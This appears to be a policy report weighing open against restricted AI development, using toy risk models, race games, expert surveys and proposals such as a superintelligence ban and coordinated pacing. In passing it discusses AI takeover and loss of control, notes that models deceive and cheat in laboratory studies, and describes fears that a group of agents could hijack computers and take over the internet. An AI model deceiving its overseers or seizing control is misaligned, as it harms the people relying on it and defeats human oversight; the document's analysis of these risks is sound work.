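Sharing powerful AI widely may protect people from a would-be dictator, but it also means more developers could lose control of it. The better policy therefore depends partly on how hard it is to align AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the two dangers as a dilemma, because misaligned AI could seize power for itself, but only aligned AI would reliably help people seize it.

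### A model of two regimes

A simple model shows how an estimate can lead to a policy. It is only an illustration, and every number in it is invented. It compares a restricted regime, in which a government licenses a few developers, with an open regime, in which many developers can build highly capable AI and publish the weights. Let h be the probability that alignment is hard. The total risk in each regime is:

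h × (loss of control if alignment is hard) + (1 − h) × (human takeover if alignment is easy) + misuse

| Risk | Restricted regime | Open regime |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control, if alignment is hard | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| AI-enabled human takeover, if alignment is easy | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Catastrophic misuse short of a takeover | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Loss of control is more likely in the open regime, because more developers can make the fatal mistake, while takeover is more likely in the restricted regime, because fewer people have the strongest AI. All three outcomes are equally bad in the model.

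The total is 0.16 + 0.15h for the restricted regime and 0.08 + 0.55h for the open one. These are equal when h is 0.20. The open regime is safer when h is lower than that, and the restricted regime is safer when h is higher.

| Probability that alignment is hard (h) | Total risk, restricted | Total risk, open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Choosing openness would nearly halve the total risk as estimated by someone who is almost sure that alignment is easy, but would increase it by half for someone who thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard.

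A person's p(doom) depends on what they expect people to do as well as on h, the model's chance that alignment is hard. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 9%. One thinks alignment is 30% likely to be hard and expects strict rules (0.30 × 0.30). The other thinks it is 15% likely to be hard and expects open AI (0.15 × 0.60). In the model, the first should favour restriction and the second should favour openness, even though both would give the same p(doom) in a survey.

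### Changing the other numbers

The threshold depends only on the differences in risk between the regimes. If T is the extra risk of takeover under restriction, and L and M are the extra risks of losing control and of misuse under openness, the threshold is (T − M) / (T + L). Here that is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.10 + 0.30), or 0.20.

| Change to the model | Restriction is safer when h is above |
|---|---|
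| None | 0.20 |
| A human takeover is half as bad as the other outcomes | 0.09 |
| A human takeover is twice as bad | 0.36 |
| Openness adds nothing to misuse | 0.25 |
| Openness adds 0.10 to misuse | 0 |
| Restriction prevents only half of the extra loss of control | 0.32 |

People can reasonably disagree about how bad a human takeover would be. A dictator would probably want to keep other people alive, and tyrannies sometimes fall. But Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. It argues that developers train AI to be kind and honest, while people willing to seize the world are likely to be worse than average and may be vengeful or sadistic. The note acknowledges that an AI takeover would mean much of this training had failed, so the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence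 about how an AI that seized power would behave.

Experts also disagree about how openness affects misuse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that openness adds little to misuse, because determined attackers already get frontier capabilities by jailbreaking closed models or by using the models' answers to train their own. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that restriction may delay defenders longer than such attackers. In Commey's illustrative baseline, a sophisticated attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, and a typical defender takes 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, the attacker would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defender a 50% chance. Publishing the weights would therefore add more to the defender's abilities than to the attacker's.

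That comparison leaves out attackers who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, and who would therefore gain almost the full benefit of a release. Including them can reverse Commey's ranking of release policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that each new open-weight model may increase the risk only slightly, but many such releases could together increase it a great deal. If the total increase reached 0.10, it would cancel the whole advantage of openness against takeovers. Even someone 99% sure that alignment is easy should then slightly favour restriction.

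Regulation may also fail to restrict anything. Developers could move to countries without such rules, or someone could steal the weights of a licensed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says no confirmed theft was known as of December 2025, but warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would have the model without its developer's safeguards, and would lack the developer's legal and commercial reasons to use it carefully.

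The best policy therefore depends heavily on a person's estimate of h, but not only on that. Two people who agree that alignment is 15% likely to be hard should choose different regimes if only one of them thinks a human takeover would be just half as bad as losing control to machines.

### What waiting is worth

In the model, the choice is permanent. In reality, a government that restricts AI today can allow open weights later, but it can't recall weights once they are public.

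The same numbers give a rough estimate of the value of waiting for more research. Someone who puts h, the probability that alignment is hard, at 0.10 should prefer openness, which has a total risk of 0.135, compared with 0.175 for restriction. Now suppose that research during a period of restriction could establish for certain whether alignment is hard. The government would then choose openness if alignment was easy, with a risk of 0.08, and keep the restrictions if it was hard, with a risk of 0.31. The expected risk would fall to about 0.10 (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.31), so waiting is worthwhile if it adds less than about three percentage points of risk.

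The same knowledge is worth only a third of a point to someone who puts h at 0.01. It is worth the most, over six points, to someone who puts h at exactly 0.20 and has no reason to prefer either regime. Real research would be less conclusive, so these figures are upper limits.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman also find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the dangers over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. But waiting helps only if people learn while they wait. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that each use of AI in a new setting is a natural experiment that reveals faults and remedies a few companies alone would not find.

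How much a delay improves safety depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the leading developer takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control on the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A regulator wants to keep the danger near 1% a month without delaying the leader by more than that year, so development can take at most 30 months.

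Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows. If research halves the danger every 2.9 months when it gets all of the developer's computing power, meeting the limit takes at least 17 months. If research is half as productive, it takes at least 34 months, and no policy can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

Gan also examines a schedule that puts all the computing power into safety at the start and then repeats the original development path. The developer doubles its computing power every six months, so after waiting a year it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest research productivity for which this schedule works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Someone who expects safety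 research to be less productive than this minimum has much less reason to support a delay, however dangerous they think AI is.

Delay may also entrench the leaders by giving the licensed companies more time to gain political influence. If a long delay raised the risk of takeover in the restricted regime from 0.15 to 0.20, the threshold in the model would rise from 0.20 to 0.29.

### The benefits that delay gives up

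The two-regime model counts only dangers and ignores what people lose while they wait for better AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this loss enormous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone were below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

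This conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to delay the launch if safety research lowers the risk each year. A delay makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The table shows the delays that, by his basic formula, maximise average life expectancy.

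| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A person's estimate of the risk can change the best wait from none to nearly a decade, and so can their view of how fast safety research will progress. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it. He therefore suggests developing AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

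He lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. An early pause might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A pause that exempted national security could move AI development into the military, and a temporary pause could become permanent.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. If their existence matters too, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of eight billion people, and even a very long delay could be worth a small reduction in risk. Attitudes to risk also matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds its results extremely sensitive to humanity's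 risk aversion, but concludes that society spends too little on AI safety even under conservative assumptions.

### When a rival is making the same choice

The analysis so far applies to a single government choosing for everyone. In practice, a developer or country that waits may fall behind those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading developers increasingly saw a need to slow down, but that none could risk doing it alone. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way to control the pace of AI development.

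In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) tests whether this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead but both would be better off if neither did. His game has two players, which could be companies or countries, and each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and the other player nothing. It also causes expected damage r, which each player suffers in full.

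Conitzer considers two extreme assumptions about the damage. The first is that two processes are twice as dangerous as one. The second is that a second process adds no danger, because AI of this kind either always ends in disaster or never does.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Player's payoff if risks add up | Player's payoff if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
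| Start | Don't start | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Don't start | Start | −r | −r |
| Don't start | Don't start | 0 | 0 |

If the risks add up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so both players start when r is below 1. When r is below 1/2, both gain from racing. At r = 1/4, for example, each gains 1/2. When r is between 1/2 and 1, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both start even though both would be better off if neither did. At r = 3/4, each ends up with −1/2 instead of 0. When r is above 1, such as 3/2, neither player should start even if the other does, because the damage to oneself is greater than the benefit.

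If the risks aren't additive, the result for r = 3/2 changes. Each player should hold back if the other does, but a player whose rival has already started might as well start too, since the damage will happen anyway. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but once one does, the other adds no further risk by lighting one too. He suspects AI developers could end up racing mostly out of habit, because everyone has always pushed ahead with less dangerous AI.

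The perceived risk therefore changes which agreement would help. An agreement needs inspections and penalties in the prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by cheating. In the flammable house, neither side wants to cheat, and each needs only good evidence that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race between countries to build superintelligence is this kind of trust problem. Conitzer is less sure that anyone can tell which game applies, because he thinks nobody understands the risks of recursive self-improvement well enough to give r a value.

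More detailed models show a similar pattern. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time and care only about profits, which a disaster would end. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither company would gain by changing alone. Racing is the only equilibrium if the risk is low, a slower pace is the only one if the risk is high, and either is possible in between. Slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is an argument for requiring companies to disclose what their internal models can do.

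Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race in which one country starts ahead of the other. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find that both countries should pause if they consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the prize for winning. If they consider it less bad than that, the leader may pause while the country behind keeps racing, because the pause is its best chance to overtake. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the 15% is only loosely based on surveys whose medians were 5% to 10%. But the result about unequal rivals doesn't depend on the exact figure.

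Conitzer's players agree about r, but real players may not. Suppose one player puts r at 1/4 and the other puts it at 3/2. The first, more confident player will start whatever the other does. The worried player should still hold back if each player's start adds to the risk, but otherwise does better by starting too, with a payoff of −1/2 instead of −3/2. An open regime has many more than two players, and a single confident developer could be enough to make the worried ones start as well.

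## Whether experts' policy views follow their estimates

Real experts don't always act on what they believe, unlike the players in a model, who choose whatever benefits them most. Some AI researchers say, when asked, that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but Conitzer observes that they "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

Testing whether experts' policy views follow from their risk estimates requires asking the same people about both and publishing how their answers relate. Two surveys from 2026, one of AI safety leaders and one of American national security specialists, covered both the size of the risk and what people should do about it, but neither survey's published results include the full comparison. Most other studies covered only policy, so they show what experts want but not whether the most worried experts want it most.

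### What safety leaders want more of

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

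The same people said whether those working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less. Work on making the long-term future good, rather than on making sure humanity survives to see it, averaged +0.51.

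Safety leaders could still be worried about misaligned AI despite the −0.14, because the question was about changes from current spending, and the field already spends heavily on alignment. Suppose it spends $90 million on misaligned AI and $10 million on human takeover, and a leader thinks misaligned AI is three times as dangerous. If spending should be proportional to danger, the right split is $75 million and $25 million, so that leader would vote for less work on misaligned AI.

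Respondents may also have interpreted the question in different ways. Anyone who assumed a fixed budget had to take money from one problem to give more to another, while anyone who assumed a growing budget could support more funding for every problem. One respondent wrote that all the problems deserved much more support, and that the answers only showed which ones seemed most neglected.

Opinions on whether to do more work on misaligned AI varied with when people expected human-level AI, which the survey defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who thought it at least 50% likely by 2032 leaned towards more work, perhaps because they thought little time was left to solve alignment. Those who gave a later date leaned clearly towards less. People with early dates also tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account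 for about 6% of the variation in estimates. The organisers didn't publish a comparison of opinions between people with high and low risk estimates, which would show directly whether policy views follow estimates.

The survey also asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, and respondents could choose up to three. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between the United States and China. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. So people who gave high estimates mostly wanted more political work. But "more policy work" could mean campaigning for a ban, drafting a liability law or advising a regulator, so wanting more of it doesn't amount to supporting a particular policy. One respondent complained that the survey had no separate category for slowing or pausing AI, which they would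 have marked "much more".

Several critics objected to the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people who largely share one outlook, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety, and had recommended memos beforehand that promoted work on human takeover. If so, the +0.78 may partly reflect what the guests had just read. An organiser replied that the guests had voted those memos up, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic pointed out that people who expect human-level AI to be far off rarely become AI safety leaders, so the sample is skewed in its views on when such AI will arrive as well as on risk.

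### How much risk security specialists would accept

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tested the link more directly by asking people in a survey how much risk they would tolerate. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 specialists, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

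The specialists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also gave the highest chance they thought society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Those whose estimate is above their limit have a reason, by their own standard, to want a change of course.

Only 56 people gave concrete answers about both how large the risk is and the most they would accept. About 25 of them (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine (16%) put it in the same range, and 22 (39%) put it in a lower one. The survey's summary combines the first two groups and reports that 61% put the risk at or above their limit. But someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% is below their limit, even though both answers fall in the range between 1% and 5%. The figures therefore show only that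 a little under half of these people think the risk is too high, not that "most" do, as a heading in the survey's appendix says.

Tolerance for risk varied about as much as the estimates. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a chance of catastrophe below 1%, while 12% would accept a chance of 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a limit. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can therefore find it unacceptable while a colleague who puts it at 10% accepts it. In the two-regime model, the threshold for restricting AI depended on how likely and how bad each outcome was, and these answers suggest that real people differ on both.

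It is less clear whether people who were over their limit wanted to slow down. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of the whole sample chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. Only 12% were strongly for safety and 2% strongly for speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't break these answers down by risk estimate. About 35 people leaned towards safety and about 25 were over their limit, so from the published totals, all of those over their limit could have leaned towards safety, or none of them.

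Someone over their limit might also have a good reason to want to go faster. When the specialists ranked the threats from AI to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, far more than chose any other threat. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese or terrorist attack using AI may conclude that the United States needs better AI sooner, while someone who mainly fears losing control of American AI will probably conclude the opposite. These two people could give the same estimate of catastrophe, because the question covered both dangers.

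The specialists' median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%. But only 26% of them put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people at 10% or more. Either they expected most losses of control to be survivable, or they were counting small failures as losses of control.

They agreed more about particular rules than about how fast AI should develop. 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were against. Only 10% would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Estimates of the risk matter less for rules like these. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon has few drawbacks, so it is worth doing whether the risk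 is 1% or 30%. Slowing all of AI would have major drawbacks, so people need to know how large the risk is before they can decide.

The institute recruited people through professional networks and their recommendations, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey.

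### Researchers who share a worry but not a remedy

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at length in August and September 2025, asking about both danger and policy. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make every other danger worse and feared that society would adapt too slowly.

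Researchers at frontier AI companies and academics disagreed about how likely AI is to improve itself explosively. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their own research through steady improvements. Academics more often thought this would take conceptual breakthroughs, for instance because a model can't reliably tell a brilliant research idea from a mediocre one.

Most of the interviewees who expressed technical doubts about explosive growth still called the automation of AI research one of the worst risks. Of the 25 interviewees, 16 expressed such doubts and 20 named that risk, so at least 11 did both. They may have thought that even a modest chance of explosive growth was serious, or that slower automation would also be dangerous.

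The interviewees also described different workplaces. Every interviewee from a frontier company reported regular discussions of self-improving AI, which managers encouraged, while one doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Conitzer attributes academics' caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. A former laboratory employee said that people inside the companies had seen one supposed limit after another turn out to be false. More sceptical interviewees replied that companies exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Both explanations could be right, and neither depends on a person's view of regulation.

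Field and colleagues describe no gap between laboratory and academic researchers in their views on governance. The interviewees as a whole were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them, but nearly all favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Where Field and colleagues quote objections to red lines, the interviewees they identify are all current or former laboratory staff or work at a nonprofit. This may reflect a difference between the groups, but a few selected quotations can't show how common such objections were among academics.

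The objections were mostly practical. A precise red line, such as a score on a particular test, may miss the danger it is meant to catch, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. A laboratory researcher called checking compliance "a nightmare", and some interviewees thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. A red line could also be drawn too early and block useful research, or too late to be of any use. Even so, a former laboratory researcher called a crude rule "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

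The preference for transparency fits what many of them expected companies to do. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, four expected public releases, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. If a few companies keep the most dangerous models internal, a government has to know what models they have before any other rule can work. People can hold this view with almost any estimate of the risk.

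David Krueger, who supervised the study, wants much more than transparency. *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports his warning that just slowing AI development won't be enough to avoid a doomsday scenario. His policy view follows his estimate, but the interviews show that others can consider the same danger urgent without reaching his conclusion.

Readers can't tell from these 25 interviewees how common any of the views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many because they had published on self-improving AI or because another interviewee had recommended them.

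### Studies that asked only about policy

The University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 didn't collect probability estimates. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 40% said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said that it should, but only 9% thought that AI's risks outnumbered its benefits. At least 31% of the researchers must therefore have opposed the fastest possible development without thinking that AI's risks outnumbered its benefits, which is a much weaker position than wanting a pause.

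The survey did find one link between a belief about AI and a view on speed. Of the researchers, 51% thought that AI research would inevitably lead to AI that performs at least as well as people at most tasks. They were more likely than the others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Among the safety leaders, those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to be more worried. The two questions differ, because something inevitable can still be far away. But the contrast suggests that expecting very powerful AI doesn't make people want to slow it down unless they also expect it to go badly.

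*Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement published by employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Its 1,171 signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A day after publication, the number of signatories had passed 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

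The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could sign to keep that option open, and someone who puts it at 50% could sign in the hope of using the option soon. The statement gives no estimates, but some signatories added comments that show how much their reasons varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted its introduction to serve the public interest. Boaz Barak, who opposes any monopoly on intelligence, also signed, so a person can want AI to be widely distributed and also want the means to slow it down.

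More than a thousand people signed the statement, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The worry therefore extends well beyond a few dissidents. But we can't estimate from the signatures what share of employees agree, since people who disagreed didn't sign.

Researchers may have become more willing to slow AI since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The original survey could not be traced, nor its sample and wording established, so the result deserves little weight. "Slowing or stopping" could cover both a researcher who wants three more months of testing and one who wants a permanent ban. It is also unclear whether the figure represents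 a real change from the 40% in London, because the earlier question was about developing AI "as quickly as possible" and the respondents may have been quite different.

### Low estimates and support for regulation

Gary Marcus dismisses talk of extinction but has long wanted stricter regulation. He told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI, and that AI systems should pass a safety review before they are widely used, as medicines do. His main reason is the harm that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as spreading false information.

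In the London survey, 77% of researchers were concerned about misinformation, 65% about companies using personal data without consent and 59% about cybercrime. A person with those worries can support strict rules on AI while putting the chance of extinction at zero. But the rules they support may differ from those meant to prevent a loss of control. A law on personal data does little to stop a misaligned superintelligence, for example, and fake news would remain a problem even if governments limited the computing power used in training. Researchers who tell a survey that they support regulation can therefore still disagree about what governments should regulate.

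A low estimate can also justify action. Ben Garfinkel puts the risk from power-seeking AI at 0.4%. If that meant extinction, the expected loss would be 32 million of the eight billion people alive today. Governments regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power to prevent far fewer deaths. Garfinkel's support for major efforts against the risk is therefore consistent with his low estimate.

### High estimates and doubts about a pause

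Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, yet his company went on building frontier models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum he and the head of Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. In September he called on the whole industry to slow down. It would have been hard to predict either position from his estimate alone, because what he supported depended on whether he thought others would slow down too.

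Rivalry with China makes it hard to judge whether experts' policy views follow their risk estimates. China has called the idea of pacing AI a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. Two Americans who both put the risk of losing control at 20% could disagree about a pause because one expects China to join it and the other expects China to use it to overtake the US. To settle their disagreement, they would need better evidence about China's intentions rather than about alignment.

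Ties to an employer may also explain why some worried people keep building AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in protest, while Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed him, stayed. Hubinger works on alignment and may well believe he can reduce the danger more from inside. But staying also lets a person keep a well-paid job, so outsiders can't tell from that choice how much each motive matters.

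Answers to a question on copyright give cleaner evidence that researchers' views differ by employer, because the question has nothing to do with extinction. In the London survey, 25% of researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were even more likely than the public to say that companies should first get explicit permission from the original creators. The difference is small and doesn't prove that working for a company changes people's minds. Field and colleagues' interviewees observed that strong believers in AI often leave universities for the laboratories, so people may choose an employer that suits their views.

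Employees gave up little by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, since it asked governments to help slow everyone at once. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that individual researchers pledge to pause their work under agreed conditions, even at some personal risk. The number who signed such a pledge would be better evidence of how far researchers' fears affect what they do.

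### Trust in government

People can also fear AI without wanting governments to control it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and writes about AI risk, has put his p(doom) at around 10%. But he argued in a 2023 essay that handing the most powerful AI to a single organisation would be dangerous in itself, and called for faster work on defensive technology that no central authority controls. In 2025 he added that he might support a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI if weaker measures, such as making people legally liable for the harm their AI does, weren't enough. A survey that offered only "more control" and "less control" as answers would have missed that he opposes permanent control by a few people but might accept a temporary cut.

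Jeremy Howard argued against licences, and saw the possibility that AI could threaten everyone as a reason not to concentrate it in a few hands. For someone who distrusts governments as much as he does, a higher estimate of AI's power strengthens the case against central control.

Only 5% of the foreign policy experts CFR surveyed in 2026 expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI development, and more than 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented. These answers could support opposite policies, either giving regulators more staff and better information or not giving them power that they will use badly.

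Many of the national security specialists seem to have chosen the first response. They most often named slow responses as the main gap in the country's defences against AI threats, and many complained that the government has to rely on AI companies' own claims because it can't test the systems itself. They also had less confidence in international coordination than in any other way of preventing a catastrophe, with 44% rating it effective. Yet 61% wanted arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Some of them must think an agreement is worth attempting even though it may well fail. That judgement depends as much on the downsides of trying as on the size of the risk.

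## What the competing views recommend for regulation

Arms control agreements are one of many policies governments could use against the dangers of AI. The table lists the main ones roughly from strictest to most permissive.

| Policy | What it requires | View of control it suits | Weights of the strongest models | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or pause | Developers stop building the most capable AI, for good or for a time | Nobody can control superintelligence, or nobody can yet | Illegal to publish | The agency that enforces the ban |
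| Coordinated pacing | Leading developers slow down together | Control is hard, but time helps | Arrive later | Companies catching up, and whoever sets the pace |
| Licensing | Officials approve training or release | Some developers will fail at control | Need approval | The regulator, and companies that can afford to comply |
| Transparency and audits | Developers disclose risks and let outsiders check | Nobody knows how hard control is | Usually legal to publish | Auditors, officials and the public |
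| Rules on uses only | Users obey rules on what they do with AI | Control is easy enough to leave to developers | Legal to publish | Anyone who builds or uses AI |
| Support for open models | Governments or donors pay for open research and models | Concentrated power is the greater danger | Published, with help | Universities, small companies and foreign governments |

Most real laws combine several of these, and people often support more than one.

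### A ban or a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the strictest of the main American proposals on 23 September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

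The ban could reach much further than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is much broader than the usual one, and some of today's models arguably meet it already. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, which Roll Call says include deceiving humans. Models have already done that in laboratory studies, so the new department would have great freedom to decide what was legal.

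The sponsors' summary has no exemption for open weights. It has the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would be impossible if thousands of people had already downloaded a copy.

A permanent ban makes most sense to someone who thinks, as Yampolskiy does, that nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Supporting the pause requires only the belief that today's methods and rules aren't good enough. In a September poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. But the question combined the pause and the ban, so the results don't show how many voters want only a pause.

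Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted something "more measured".

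People who fear a human takeover have a different reason to hesitate, because the president would choose the head of a department that decides which AI companies can operate. They would also want to know whether the ban covered the army and the intelligence agencies. If it didn't, the government would have exclusive access to the banned AI, which would make a coup easier.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, which had not passed it by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

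### Coordinated pacing

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI down without stopping it. His reasons, given in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

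He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

This plan suits people who think alignment is hard but that research can solve it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. Today's models deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a similar view. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to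 keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

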